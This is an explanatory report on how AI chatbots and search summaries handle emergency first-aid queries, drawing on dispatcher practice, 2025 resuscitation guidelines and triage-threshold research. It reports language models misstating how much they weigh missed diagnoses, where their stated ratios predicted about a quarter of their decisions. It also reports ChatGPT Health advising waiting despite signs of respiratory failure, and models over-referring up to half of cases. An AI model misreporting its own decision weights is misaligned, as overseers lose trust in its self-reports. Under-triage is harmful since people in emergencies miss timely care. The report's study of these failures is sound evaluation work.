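# How AI answer systems should handle urgent first-aid and emergency queries

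## What is an emergency query, and what can an answer system do with one?

A message to an AI system is an emergency query if it suggests that someone may die or suffer lasting harm unless help comes within minutes or hours. One example is "my dad collapsed and is making snoring noises what do i do". Chatbots, voice assistants and the AI summaries above search results all receive such messages, sometimes while the emergency is still happening.

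The writer does not mention the father's age, whether he answers to his name, or where they are. The most worrying possibility is cardiac arrest, in which the heart stops pumping blood. Gasping or snoring breaths, known as agonal breathing, can continue for a while after that and are easily mistaken for normal breathing. Resuscitation Council UK (2025), which writes the British resuscitation guidelines, advises rescuers to assume cardiac arrest in anyone who is unresponsive and breathing abnormally, and to start CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation, which is chest compressions with or without breaths) if they are in any doubt. The cause could also be a seizure, a faint, or an opioid overdose, whose signs include choking or gurgling sounds and loss of consciousness (American Heart Association, 2025). The British advice is to call 999 for any unresponsive person, so the writer can take the first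 step without knowing the cause.

An answer system is a chatbot, voice assistant or search summary that replies in its own words, unlike older search engines, which only listed links. It uses a language model, a program that developers train on a very large body of text to produce likely continuations, and then train further on examples and ratings of good replies. The model receives the user's message as text, which a voice assistant may first transcribe from speech. Many products also search the web and add passages from the pages they find to the model's input, a step called retrieval. The model then generates the reply piece by piece, drawing on those passages, its training, or both. Developers can also add fixed elements, such as a banner with a hotline number that appears when a separate check flags the conversation.

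With a typed query, the system has only the writer's description. It cannot see the father's chest or hear his breathing, and it may not have the location it needs to give the right emergency number.

### How many people ask

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) gives the largest recent figure, saying that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. Five weeks earlier, in June, OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) had put the number at 230 million. OpenAI does not explain how it counted in either case, and the June number may already have been old, so the gap is poor evidence of growth. In January, OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) gave a daily figure of more than 40 million for ChatGPT as a whole. A press release, Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), wrongly attributes that daily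 figure to ChatGPT Health, a dedicated product that had only just launched.

In a June survey of 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center, 34% said they use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to go to a doctor, which is the question a triage nurse answers. KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. KFF's *1 in 3 Adults Are Turning to AI Chatbots for Health Information* (2026) reports that most of those who had turned to AI for health information wanted immediate advice.

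They also ask at hours when few doctors are available. About seven in ten health conversations with ChatGPT fall outside normal clinic hours, as Healthcare Dive reported from OpenAI's January document. That is less striking than it sounds, since a clinic open nine to five on weekdays covers only about a quarter of the week. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* has a more telling pattern. Its researchers analysed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in American panel and found that about one in ten was mainly about health, rising to about one in eight around 5 and 6 in the morning. (This is a share of each hour's conversations. The number of health questions at dawn may still be small.)

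None of these sources includes a count of emergencies, but if even one in ten thousand of OpenAI's 300 million weekly askers had an emergency, that would be 30,000 people a week.

### Who is writing, and how plainly

Whether a query is an emergency query depends on what the message suggests, not on the outcome. If the father only fainted and wakes up a minute later, his child still sent an emergency query.

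Some messages about emergencies are not emergency queries. "How do you treat an unconscious casualty with agonal breathing?" may come from someone revising for a first-aid course, who wants the full sequence with the reasons for each step. Someone kneeling beside a casualty needs to know what to do first. Wording such as "my dad", the present tense or missing punctuation often shows that the emergency is happening now, but many messages have no such sign. "Signs of agonal breathing" could come from either person. The system can serve both without guessing who is asking if it opens with a line for anyone facing the emergency right now, which takes the student only a second or two to read.

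It also matters whether the writer is the patient. A bystander can do chest compressions, fetch a defibrillator and report what the patient looks like. A patient can describe the pain but may soon lose consciousness, so may need to unlock the front door and ring for help while still able to. The writer may also be somewhere else, such as a daughter on the phone to her mother in another country, who has just started slurring her words. Telling the daughter to start first aid is useless, and her local emergency number may be the wrong one.

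Some emergency queries, unlike the one about the father's collapse, don't sound urgent. One example is "been taking extra paracetamol for my tooth since yesterday, feel fine, can i have more tonight". The writer is asking about toothache, but too much paracetamol can destroy the liver in someone who still feels well, and treatment works best early. Ashwin Ramaswamy, who led the evaluation that Mount Sinai describes, said that ChatGPT Health did well on textbook emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions but struggled where the danger was not immediately obvious.

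### How much time there is

Cardiac arrest leaves the least time to act. *The New European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025*, a summary of the European guidance, puts the crucial period at the first three to five minutes. Ambulances seldom arrive that fast, so people nearby have to act. According to the American Heart Association, about 350,000 people a year in the United States have a cardiac arrest outside hospital, and nine in ten die. Early CPR could double or triple a person's chance of survival, but only about 41% of adults get it before the ambulance crew arrives. Resuscitation Council UK estimates that survival is two to four times as likely when bystanders give CPR and also use an automated external defibrillator, the public device that checks the heart's rhythm and can deliver a shock. Both estimates probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because people who get early help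 are also more likely to have collapsed in front of somebody.

A completely blocked airway also cuts off oxygen, leaving a similar few minutes to act. For a conscious adult or child who is choking, the American Heart Association now recommends repeated cycles of five back blows followed by five abdominal thrusts until the object comes out or the person becomes unresponsive. Unresponsiveness is the dangerous outcome, since choking can cause cardiac arrest. Breathing emergencies and asphyxia of all kinds account for more than 9% of adult cardiac arrests outside hospital in the United States and 39% of those in children. Severe bleeding is similarly urgent because a wound to a large artery can kill within minutes, so hard pressure on the wound cannot wait for the ambulance.

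Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction that can close the airway or collapse the circulation, also progresses within minutes. Resuscitation Council UK's *Emergency treatment of anaphylaxis* (2021) calls for a second dose of adrenaline after five minutes if problems with the airway, breathing or circulation persist. NICE (2026), which writes clinical guidance for England, allows staff to consider discharge after two hours' observation if, among other conditions, the patient had adrenaline within 30 minutes of onset and responded well within 5 to 10 minutes. These are treatment intervals, not times to death, but they roughly indicate how quickly anaphylaxis progresses.

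Stroke allows more time for treatment. Hospitals generally give clot-dissolving drugs within about four and a half hours of the first symptoms, and can remove some clots mechanically later than that. Brain tissue keeps dying during that time, so treatment is still urgent.

How an answer system can do harm depends on which of these time limits applies. In a cardiac arrest, a long preamble or an extra round of typing uses up time the patient needs. Twenty seconds of reading will hardly change the course of a stroke, but advice to see the family doctor in the morning could make the patient miss the treatment altogether.

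### What the system can do

Six actions are open to it, though not every product can take all of them.

- It can give instructions. For the father these would be chest compressions: hands on the centre of the chest, pushing 100 to 120 times a minute to a depth of 5 to 6 centimetres, as Resuscitation Council UK sets out.
- It can point to emergency services or to a hotline. OpenAI designed ChatGPT Health, for instance, to direct people at high risk of suicide to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline in the United States, though Mount Sinai's researchers found that these alerts appeared inconsistently.
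- It can ask a question. "Does he respond when you shout?" is one; for the toothache it would be how many tablets, of what strength, since when. OpenAI names asking for missing context among the abilities it is working to improve in ChatGPT.
- It can abstain, which means declining to give the instructions or the judgement that the person asked for. Refusing to approve another dose of paracetamol is abstention, and so is a bare statement that an AI cannot give medical advice.
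- It can hand the conversation over to a person, such as a nurse or a crisis counsellor, if the company running it has someone on duty.
- It can place a call. Software on a phone or a smart speaker may be able to dial the emergency number itself, or, short of that, show a button that dials when the user taps it.

Escalation means bringing in emergency services, a hotline or another person, whether the system advises the user to do it or does it itself. Pointing to emergency services, handing over and placing a call are all forms of escalation.

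Most good replies combine several of these. For the father, a reply could be: "Call 999 now and put the phone on speaker. If he doesn't wake up and his breathing isn't normal, push hard and fast on the middle of his chest. Snoring or gasping is not normal breathing." This reply escalates and instructs, and it turns the question of whether he responds into a condition his child can check without typing an answer. Once the call connects, a dispatcher (the trained person who answers, sends help and gives instructions by phone) can take over. Abstention can also be part of a combined reply. Instead of only declining to approve more paracetamol, a system can also send the writer to urgent medical advice.

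The system has to choose which action to put first. A question placed before "call 999" delays the call while a frightened person reads it, answers it and reads the reply. Resuscitation Council UK changed its own sequence in a similar way in 2025, so rescuers no longer need to confirm abnormal breathing before they ring and instead check it while they wait for an answer. Asking a question first is easier to defend in the paracetamol case, because whether the person needs a hospital at all may depend on the number of tablets, and spending half a minute finding out does little harm.

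### Triage and its two errors

Each of these replies depends on a judgement about urgency. Triage is the sorting of cases by how soon they need care. The collapsed father should come before someone with a twisted ankle, even if the message about the ankle arrived first. Triage gives each case a disposition, which is the level of care the system advises. The levels might range from an ambulance now, as for the father, through an emergency department or a doctor within two days, to care at home.

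Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the case needs. Mount Sinai reports that in one of its tests, ChatGPT Health identified early warning signs of respiratory failure in an asthma case but still advised waiting. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the case needs, such as sending a healthy adult to the emergency department for a day-old runny nose with no other symptoms. Identifying either error requires a judgment about how urgent the case is. In the ChatGPT Health study, three doctors made that judgment for each case, using the guidelines of 56 medical societies. Where doctors would disagree about the urgency, the number of errors counted depends on whose judgment is used.

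A disposition can also be right while the rest of the reply is wrong. Suppose the system tells the father's child to call an ambulance, then to roll him onto his side and wait. The advice to call is correct, but if his heart has stopped, waiting delays the CPR that could keep him alive.

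## How do emergency dispatchers and first-aid guidelines handle the same situation?

If the father's child dials 999 instead of typing to a chatbot, a dispatcher answers. Like the chatbot, the dispatcher cannot see the patient and has to get a frightened stranger to do the right thing quickly. Ambulance services have refined their method over decades, so the emergency call is a natural model for an answer system, though parts of it depend on things only a dispatcher has.

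### The call, step by step

The dispatcher usually asks for the location first. With an address, an ambulance can set off even if the line then goes dead.

The dispatcher then asks two questions about the patient, which the European Resuscitation Council's public brochure, *The ERC Guidelines 2025 on Resuscitation for Everyone* (2025), gives as "Is the person conscious?" and "Are they breathing normally?" If the answer to both is no, the dispatcher assumes cardiac arrest and moves straight to CPR, a rule that the American Heart Association (2025) endorses under the name "No-No-Go". The dispatcher does not need to know why the father collapsed or what illnesses he has. Researchers have tried other ways of checking for breathing, such as asking the caller to lay a hand on the patient's stomach. According to the American Red Cross's *Dispatcher/Telecommunicator-Assisted CPR*, none has done better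 than the two questions, though no randomised trial has compared them.

The dispatcher sends an ambulance while still talking to the caller, who puts the phone on speaker to free both hands. Resuscitation Council UK wants call handlers to assume that the caller has never learned CPR and to coach chest compressions alone. If the caller mentions knowing how to give rescue breaths, the call handler switches to cycles of 30 compressions and two breaths. The call handler asks about a defibrillator only once compressions are under way. If a second person is there, the call handler can use a national database to direct them to the nearest device. The ambulance service can also alert trained volunteers nearby. The dispatcher normally stays on the line until the crew takes over.

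An answer system can copy a dispatcher's two questions and coaching, but it usually cannot send an ambulance, find a defibrillator or alert volunteers. Even perfect CPR instructions from a chatbot therefore do not replace the call to emergency services.

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, timed 654 calls about confirmed cardiac arrests in Copenhagen. Dispatchers took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise the arrest, and when they gave CPR instructions, they started at about 2.5 minutes. These times include a 15-second handover from the police, who answer Danish emergency calls. That 2.5-minute delay is half or more of the three to five minutes that matter most, and any time the caller first spends typing to a chatbot adds to it. Nearly half of the callers were alone with the emergency,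 so nobody else could have made the call while they read a screen.

### Why agonal breathing defeats callers

The question about breathing is much harder to answer than the other one. Agonal breaths come from reflexes in the lowest part of the brain. The European Resuscitation Council lists the sounds people report as gasping, moaning, sighing, gurgling, groaning and snorting. These breaths do not supply useful oxygen, but they sound like a sign of life to a son or daughter, who honestly tells the dispatcher that their father is breathing. The dispatcher may then conclude that he has fainted.

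Cardiac arrest can be hard to recognise in other situations too. Someone who goes into arrest during hard exercise may seem to be breathing heavily, often with open eyes. Resuscitation Council UK added a warning about this in 2025 because its 2021 guidance had stressed slow or laboured breathing, which could have led rescuers to miss an arrest in a panting athlete. An arrest can also begin with brief seizure-like movement, so the advice is to check the person's breathing as soon as the movement stops.

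*Diagnosis of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest by Emergency Medical Dispatch* (Drennan, Geri and colleagues, 2020) found that studies consistently reported agonal breathing as one of the biggest barriers to recognizing cardiac arrest. Training helps dispatchers identify it. In a 2017 study by Hardeland and colleagues, included in the review, dispatchers misread agonal breathing in 25% of calls before a course of teaching, simulation and feedback, and in 10% afterwards.

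A dispatcher can sometimes hear the gasps over the phone, but a system reading typed text cannot. However, the child's message about the father includes the most important clue, the word "snoring", even though the child doesn't know what it means. A system that replied "is he breathing?" would be ignoring that clue.

### How often dispatchers recognise a cardiac arrest

Two figures describe a dispatcher's accuracy in recognising cardiac arrest. Sensitivity is the share of cardiac arrests that the dispatcher recognises, and specificity is the share of people not in cardiac arrest for whom the dispatcher correctly rules it out.

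Drennan and colleagues reviewed 47 studies covering 926,749 patients. In the 46 studies of adults or mixed ages, sensitivity for recognising cardiac arrest ranged from 0.46 to 0.98, with a median of 0.79, so a typical dispatch centre missed about one arrest in five. Only 12 of these studies gave enough information to calculate specificity, which ranged from 0.32 to 1.00, with a median of 0.99.

The spread in specificity comes partly from which calls the researchers counted. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 emergency calls concern an unconscious person, and 10 of those 40 are cardiac arrests. The dispatcher wrongly suspects an arrest in 10 of the other 30, and in no other calls. Specificity is then 980 out of 990, or 99%, over all the calls, but 20 out of 30, or 67%, over unconscious patients only. The dispatcher's decisions are the same in both calculations, but the higher figure mostly reflects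 calls about problems such as broken wrists, which nobody would mistake for a cardiac arrest.

The studies also used different definitions of recognition: some required the dispatcher to identify the arrest, while others counted an offer of CPR instructions. Drennan and colleagues judged 18 of the 47 studies to be at high risk of bias and declined to pool the results. An AI system could therefore appear better or worse than dispatchers depending on which human figure is used. A fair comparison needs the same kind of calls for both, and 0.79 is only a reasonable first guess at human sensitivity.

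The review found no clear difference between dispatch protocols, or between dispatchers with and without a medical background. Training did seem to help with difficult calls. Meischke and colleagues randomly assigned 157 American dispatchers to simulation training or to none. On the more challenging calls, the trained group recognised the need for CPR 68% of the time, compared with 53% for the untrained group.

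The evidence for children is very thin. A single study, with 122 cardiac arrests among about 53,000 patients, found that dispatchers recognized 71% of the arrests (a sensitivity of 0.71). Only 4% of the children they suspected of being in cardiac arrest actually were.

This many false alarms may still be acceptable. Drennan, Geri and colleagues (2019) urge dispatch centres to reduce missed arrests even if false alarms rise, in *Dispatch Diagnosis of Cardiac Arrest (BLS)*, a statement for the International Liaison Committee on Resuscitation, which reviews the evidence for resuscitation councils worldwide. Someone who might be in cardiac arrest needs an ambulance anyway. Unneeded compressions can break ribs and occasionally cause more serious harm, but a missed arrest usually means death. The committee also strongly recommends that every centre use a standard set of questions or criteria, though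 it rates the evidence for this as very low certainty.

### Does coaching by phone save lives?

The case for coaching callers through CPR by phone is that it leads more bystanders to give CPR, which is associated with much higher survival. Both findings come largely from observational studies. A direct test would require dispatchers to withhold instructions from some callers at random, which no ethics committee is likely to approve.

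Trials have instead compared one kind of coaching with another. In most studies of adults, compressions alone worked as well as compressions with breaths, or slightly better. The international committee therefore strongly recommends compression-only coaching, although the American Red Cross notes that the committee rates the evidence as low-certainty. The committee also reasons that more bystanders may be willing to start if they aren't asked to give breaths. The TANGO2 trial, due to finish in 2028, is testing whether compressions alone also work at least as well when the bystander has had CPR training.

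Several studies suggest that simpler language for compressions leads to better CPR, which should carry over to written instructions. Video instructions look promising, but their benefit is harder to judge. Among 2,109 Korean adults whose bystanders received coaching, the odds of survival to hospital discharge were 1.8 times as high with video instructions as with audio, after adjustment for age, illness and location. However, callers who can set up a video link during an emergency may also be calmer or have someone else with them, and the study did not adjust for either.

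Strong advice on weak evidence is normal in resuscitation, because trials are hard to run and delay leads to deaths. Only 11 of the 760 recommendations in the American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines rest on the highest grade of evidence.

### An AI model that listens to the call

Copenhagen's emergency service, where nurses and paramedics answer the calls, has run one of the few randomised trials of AI in this setting. Blomberg and colleagues tested a machine-learning model that estimated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far in the call. If the probability passed a set threshold, an alert could appear on the dispatcher's screen.

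Between September 2018 and December 2019, the model processed 169,049 calls. The researchers randomised 5,242 of the calls it flagged. Dispatchers saw the alert in about half of these, and in the rest the software recorded the alert without displaying it. Most of the randomised calls turned out not to be cardiac arrests. The researchers excluded those, along with cases such as repeat calls and patients already receiving CPR, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

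Dispatchers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 cardiac arrests (93.1%), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5%) for those who did not see it. Chance could explain the difference (P = .15), and recognition took 1.7 minutes in both groups.

Yet the model recognized cardiac arrests better than the dispatchers did, with a sensitivity of 85.0% against their 77.5% over all the calls it processed. Its alerts also came about 20 seconds before dispatchers reached the same conclusion. But the dispatchers did not act on the alerts consistently. They would have caught the 22 arrests they missed if they had acted on every alert they saw.

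Dispatchers had some reason to be wary of the model's alerts, since only 17.8% pointed to a real arrest, compared with 55.8% of their own suspicions. Frequent false alarms soon teach people to trust their own judgment instead. The tool also gave no reasons for its alerts, as *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) points out, so dispatchers could not check whether an alert was based on something real.

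The trial's design also left little room for improvement. The researchers had planned for a gain of ten percentage points, but dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of the arrests, so recognising every arrest would have added only 9.5 points. The rate was already high because the trial included only calls the model had flagged, and in those calls the caller's words probably made the arrest easy to recognise. The trial may therefore have excluded the arrests that dispatchers most needed help recognising.

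The accuracy figures come from a 2018 model, built long before today's language models. A more accurate model would raise fewer false alarms, but dispatchers would still have to be willing to act on its alerts.

### What the resuscitation councils say about AI

In *Systems saving lives Guidelines*, written for Resuscitation Council UK, Lockey, Bradfield and colleagues (2025) say that AI shows potential to improve outcomes after cardiac arrest but is not ready for routine clinical use. For now, they would limit it to research or controlled settings. Their sentence matches the one in the European guidelines word for word, and Lockey helped write both, so the two are not independent judgements.

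A public draft of the *European Resuscitation Council Guidelines 2025* (Semeraro, Schnaubelt and colleagues, 2025) mentions early recognition, resuscitation and the care that follows as areas where AI might help. Using AI in a controlled setting first lets researchers examine its safety, effectiveness and ethics before wider use.

"Routine clinical use" most naturally means use by ambulance services and hospitals. If so, the position gives little guidance to makers of general chatbots, because a user whose father has collapsed is not in a controlled setting and the chatbot has to reply with something. The position does suggest that a chatbot should get the user to a dispatcher as fast as possible and not present itself as a substitute for one.

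### How nurses sort the less obvious cases

Most people who call a health line are not reporting a cardiac arrest, and two questions are not enough to triage them. Many countries have separate phone lines on which nurses choose the level of care, from an ambulance to care at home.

The nurse starts by picking a protocol for the main complaint, such as headache, chest pain or fever in a child. Each protocol is a list of questions in order of urgency, with the most alarming at the top. The nurse works down the list and stops at the first "yes", which fixes the disposition. An invented and much simplified protocol for toothache might run like this:

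1. Is it hard to breathe, or to swallow your own saliva? If yes, call an ambulance now.
2. Is your face or jaw swollen, and do you have a fever? If yes, get urgent care today.
3. Is the pain still severe after ordinary painkillers? If yes, see a dentist within a day.
4. If the answer to all of these is no, look after it at home and book a routine appointment.

A caller whose throat is swelling shut gets an ambulance after one question, while someone with a mild ache can safely wait through the whole list. The order also protects against false reassurance, because the nurse rules out the dangerous causes before hearing details that make the case sound ordinary. Two nurses who get the same answers should recommend the same level of care, though most services let a nurse override the list if something sounds wrong. Because the list is fixed, software can run it too.

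The method is weakest at the start, when the nurse picks the protocol. The person in the previous section who had been taking extra paracetamol for tooth pain might answer "no" three times on the list above and be advised to stay at home, while the real danger, liver damage, is covered by the overdose protocol. A careful nurse asks what the caller has already taken and switches protocol if the answer suggests an overdose. An answer system also has to check for life-threatening problems beyond the complaint the person names.

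There is also no good evidence on how accurately dispatchers sort emergency calls across the whole range of complaints. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a 2018 review of 18 ambulance dispatch studies, rated the quality of the evidence as low to very low. Only two of the studies reported a full set of accuracy measures along with both over-triage and under-triage. If a study reports only under-triage, a service that sends everyone to hospital can look safe.

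### What changed in October 2025

The European and American guidelines both changed in October 2025, so some earlier first-aid advice is now out of date. A system that searches the web may retrieve older pages that still give this advice.

The main European change, which Resuscitation Council UK also adopted, is that rescuers now ring before they check the breathing. The European Resuscitation Council (2025) notes that its 2021 guideline had rescuers confirm abnormal breathing first. Under the new order, callers no longer have to make the hardest judgement before they ring. Someone who mistakes agonal gasps for breathing will already have a dispatcher on the line to correct the mistake.

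In the United States, older sources are most likely to be out of date on choking. American guidance for adults and children used to start with abdominal thrusts but now starts with back blows, as European guidance already did. The American Heart Association cites an observational study in which back blows seemed to clear the airway better, and it also wanted one sequence to teach for all ages. Babies under a year old, however, get five back blows and then five chest thrusts with the heel of one hand, because abdominal thrusts can injure their organs.

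The American guideline has also changed its advice on CPR for babies. It drops the technique of pressing with two fingers, which instructors had taught for decades, and now recommends using the heel of one hand, or both thumbs with the hands wrapped around the baby's chest. In a registry study of real resuscitations, no stretch of two-finger compressions met the association's standards, though rescuers had rarely used the technique. A language model's training text will contain the two-finger version far more often than the new advice, so this is a good test of a system's answers.

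American dispatchers now also have separate instructions for adults and children, coaching compressions alone for an adult and compressions with breaths for a child. An adult's heart often stops suddenly, while there is still oxygen in the blood. A child's usually stops because breathing has failed or the child is in shock, so compressions alone may circulate blood with little oxygen in it. It is therefore useful for an answer system to establish the patient's age early, because "My son collapsed" could refer to a toddler or a man of forty.

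### Where American and European advice still differ

For a child in cardiac arrest, the European Resuscitation Council recommends five rescue breaths before the first compressions. American courses have long taught rescuers to start with compressions and then give two breaths.

The advice also differs for someone who collapses in bed. Resuscitation Council UK says to leave them there, start CPR at once and press deeper to make up for the mattress. The American Heart Association recommends having the patient on a firm surface, with their chest at about the height of the rescuer's knees. The British advice is easier for a lone rescuer to follow, because moving a heavy adult to the floor takes time and may be impossible.

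Competent experts working from thin evidence disagree on these points, and a system could defend following either side. It should follow one side consistently, preferably the one used where the patient is, because the dispatcher will give the same advice. A frightened caller who gets conflicting advice from a chatbot and the dispatcher may stop to wonder which is right.

The American Heart Association's *Top Things to Know* (2025) recommends cognitive aids, such as checklists and flowcharts, for health professionals during a resuscitation, but not for lay rescuers, probably because reading the steps would delay chest compressions. A numbered list of CPR steps in a chat window is close to such an aid. A caller can follow a voice on speakerphone without looking away from the patient.

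## How likely must an emergency be before the system says to call for help?

Ambulance services accept false alarms about cardiac arrest because a missed arrest is much worse. The same trade-off applies to every complaint an answer system handles, from a collapse to a rash.

The decision depends on a factual judgement about how likely the person is to have an emergency, and a value judgement about how much worse it is to miss an emergency than to send someone to hospital unnecessarily. Two doctors can agree that a patient with chest pain has a 5% chance of a heart attack and still disagree about sending her in, and more medical knowledge would not settle their disagreement.

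### The referral threshold

The standard way to combine the two judgements dates from 1975, when the physicians Pauker and Kassirer asked how probable a disease must be before a doctor should treat it. Their answer, as *The threshold model revisited* explains, is the probability at which treating and not treating have the same expected value. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?*, a study from rural Burkina Faso, applies the idea more widely, including to referral to a higher level of care.

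Let p be the probability of an emergency, C_FN the cost of missing one (a false negative) and C_FP the cost of an unnecessary referral (a false positive). A system that refers the person is wrong only if there is no emergency, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. A system that does not refer has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Referring is the better choice when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to p > p*, where

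p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This p* is the referral threshold. It depends only on the ratio C_FN/C_FP, which is how many times worse a missed emergency is than an unnecessary referral. At a ratio of 1, the system should refer only if an emergency is more likely than not. A ratio of 5 lowers the threshold to 17%, a ratio of 10 to 9%, and a ratio of 100 to 1%. The doctor who sends in the patient with a 5% chance of a heart attack must therefore think a missed heart attack is at least 19 times as bad as an unnecessary referral.

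C_FN measures how much difference referral makes to someone with the emergency, not how bad the illness is. If the hospital could do nothing for a fatal condition, C_FN would be small.

### The cost ratios that models use by default

Developers rarely tell a model what cost ratio to use, but its decisions imply one. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) inferred these ratios for six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each at three settings for how much the model reasons before answering, for a total of 18 configurations.

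They reused the patient cases from the ChatGPT Health study. They asked the model for the probability that each patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, whether the patient should go to the emergency department now, yes or no. Comparing the answers across all the cases shows roughly the probability at which a model switches from no to yes. A model that switches at about 9% is behaving as if a missed emergency were ten times as bad as an unnecessary visit.

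The probabilities also show how well a model ranks emergencies above non-emergencies, regardless of the threshold it uses. The usual measure is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen emergency a higher probability than a randomly chosen non-emergency. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The models in the main comparison scored 0.95 to 0.99.

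The models ranked the cases about equally well but made different decisions. When not told how to weigh missed emergencies against needless referrals, GPT-5.4, Claude Fable 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro caught 94% to 100% of emergencies and needlessly referred 12% to 28% of the other cases. ChatGPT Health had caught only 48% of emergencies, with a false-alarm rate of about 10%, although it reportedly ran on GPT-5-mini, which also ranked the cases well. Yamin and colleagues conclude that much of the product's under-triage came from setting the threshold for referral too high, rather than from failing to recognise which patients were sicker.

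If so, a developer should be able to improve a model's decisions by stating a cost ratio in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues tried seven ratios, from 1:100 to 100:1. At ratios of 5 and 10, GPT-5-mini with reasoning caught roughly 50% more emergencies without making more unnecessary referrals. The GPT and DeepSeek models followed the stated ratio well with reasoning on, but GPT-5-mini and the DeepSeek models barely responded to it with reasoning off or at its minimum. The Claude models adjusted in the right direction but too little, especially at extreme ratios.

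Measuring the ratio a model uses is more reliable than asking the model for it. In an earlier study of four diagnostic tasks, *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) found that models often exaggerated how heavily they weighed missed diagnoses. When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, the ratios it reported predicted about a quarter of its decisions, while those the researchers inferred from its behaviour predicted 82%.

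### How far the threshold explains the failures

The threshold does not explain everything that went wrong with ChatGPT Health. At the product's false-alarm rate, GPT-5-mini's probabilities should have allowed the product to catch more emergencies than it did. Yamin and colleagues suggest that the product may not have weighed missed emergencies against false alarms consistently. The gain from prompting GPT-5-mini also suggests that the threshold was not the only problem, because moving a threshold to catch more emergencies normally causes more false alarms too. Yamin and colleagues could not test the product itself, because the version in the original study is no longer available and OpenAI has not disclosed its instructions or safeguards.

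The AUROC of 0.95 to 0.99 is based on 64 emergencies, but these are only four distinct written cases, each in 16 versions that differ in details such as race and sex. A larger analysis raises the number of emergencies to 640 by including patients who needed urgent attention but perhaps not an emergency department. Its AUROC of 0.88 to 0.94 is probably a better guide to how models rank less clear-cut cases.

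Psychiatric cases show a similar pattern. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that chatbots put cases in a similar order of urgency and differed mainly in where they drew the lines between levels of care. Adjusting those lines for each chatbot improved accuracy without missing more emergencies, although the researchers tested the adjustment only on reworded versions of the same cases. (Both research teams include Microsoft employees, and Microsoft makes a health assistant of its own.)

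Most of the models in the study by Yamin and colleagues also gave poorly calibrated probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about one in five of the cases it rates at 20% will be emergencies. A model that gives a 5% probability to patients whose real risk is 30% may still rank them above everyone else and have an excellent AUROC, but a system with a 9% threshold will send none of them to hospital. The model's implied cost ratio would be misleading too. If it referred everyone it rated above 4%, it would look extremely cautious, but only because its probabilities were too low.

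Yamin and colleagues suggest that a hospital could have clinicians review a sample of local cases, then choose the cut-off that gives the lowest total cost on that sample. This cut-off may differ from the one the formula gives, because it corrects for the model's tendency to overstate or understate risk. It should keep working as long as the model still ranks patients well and makes similar errors.

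### When emergencies are rare

Even an accurate system raises many false alarms if few of its users have an emergency. For example, if 10,000 people describe symptoms and 200 of them (2%) have an emergency, a system that catches 95% of emergencies and wrongly refers 12% of everyone else would miss ten emergencies. It would correctly send 190 people to hospital and needlessly send 1,176, so only about one referral in seven would be right.

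Whether that is too many depends on the alternative. The table gives results for these 10,000 people under three systems: the invented one, one with ChatGPT Health's error rates, and a very cautious one. The last column compares the first row with referring nobody, and each later row with the row above it.

| Emergencies caught | False-alarm rate | Correct referrals | Needless referrals | Extra needless referrals per extra emergency caught |
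|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48% | 10% | 96 | 980 | 10 |
| 95% | 12% | 190 | 1,176 | 2 |
| 100% | 28% | 200 | 2,744 | 157 |

Moving from the first row to the second adds about two unnecessary referrals for each extra emergency caught, which almost anyone would accept. Moving from the second to the third adds 157 for each one, which is worth doing only if a missed emergency is more than 157 times as bad as an unnecessary referral. That may be true for a suspected cardiac arrest, but hardly for a problem that can safely wait until the evening.

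The share of users who have emergencies matters as much as the system's error rates. If 20% of the same 10,000 people had emergencies, two thirds of the hypothetical system's referrals would be correct. A cut-off that works well on a test set with many emergencies may therefore send far too many people to hospital once the public uses the system.

Noora Health, a non-profit that supports families after hospital stays in India, uses a system that helps nurses spot emergencies in WhatsApp messages, mostly about pregnancy and newborn babies. *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in real use the system flagged 18.7% of 152,421 messages, and that nurses marked 17.8% of the flags as false alarms. The true share is probably higher, because 38% of the flags were wrong on a clinician-labelled test set. About a third of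 the messages in that set were emergencies, which should make false alarms less common than in real use. Busy nurses may not mark every false alarm. An earlier version of the system raised so many false alarms that they became a bottleneck.

Developers can also reduce false alarms by making the system better at judging urgency. In *ALLMTS* (Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues, 2026), language models worked through the guidelines that telephone nurses use. Without the guidelines, models sent up to 50% of cases to more urgent care than they needed. With them, the figure was at most 2%, and under-triage stayed low.

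### What an unnecessary referral costs

Crowding is the most serious possible harm, because long waits in emergency departments are linked to deaths. Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department*, studied more than five million patients admitted to English hospitals. They estimated one extra death for every 82 patients who waited more than six to eight hours to reach a ward. Howlett, Cameron and Wood (2026), writing on the Royal College of Emergency Medicine's website, estimated one extra death for every 69 medical patients who waited over four hours for a bed after the decision to admit them.

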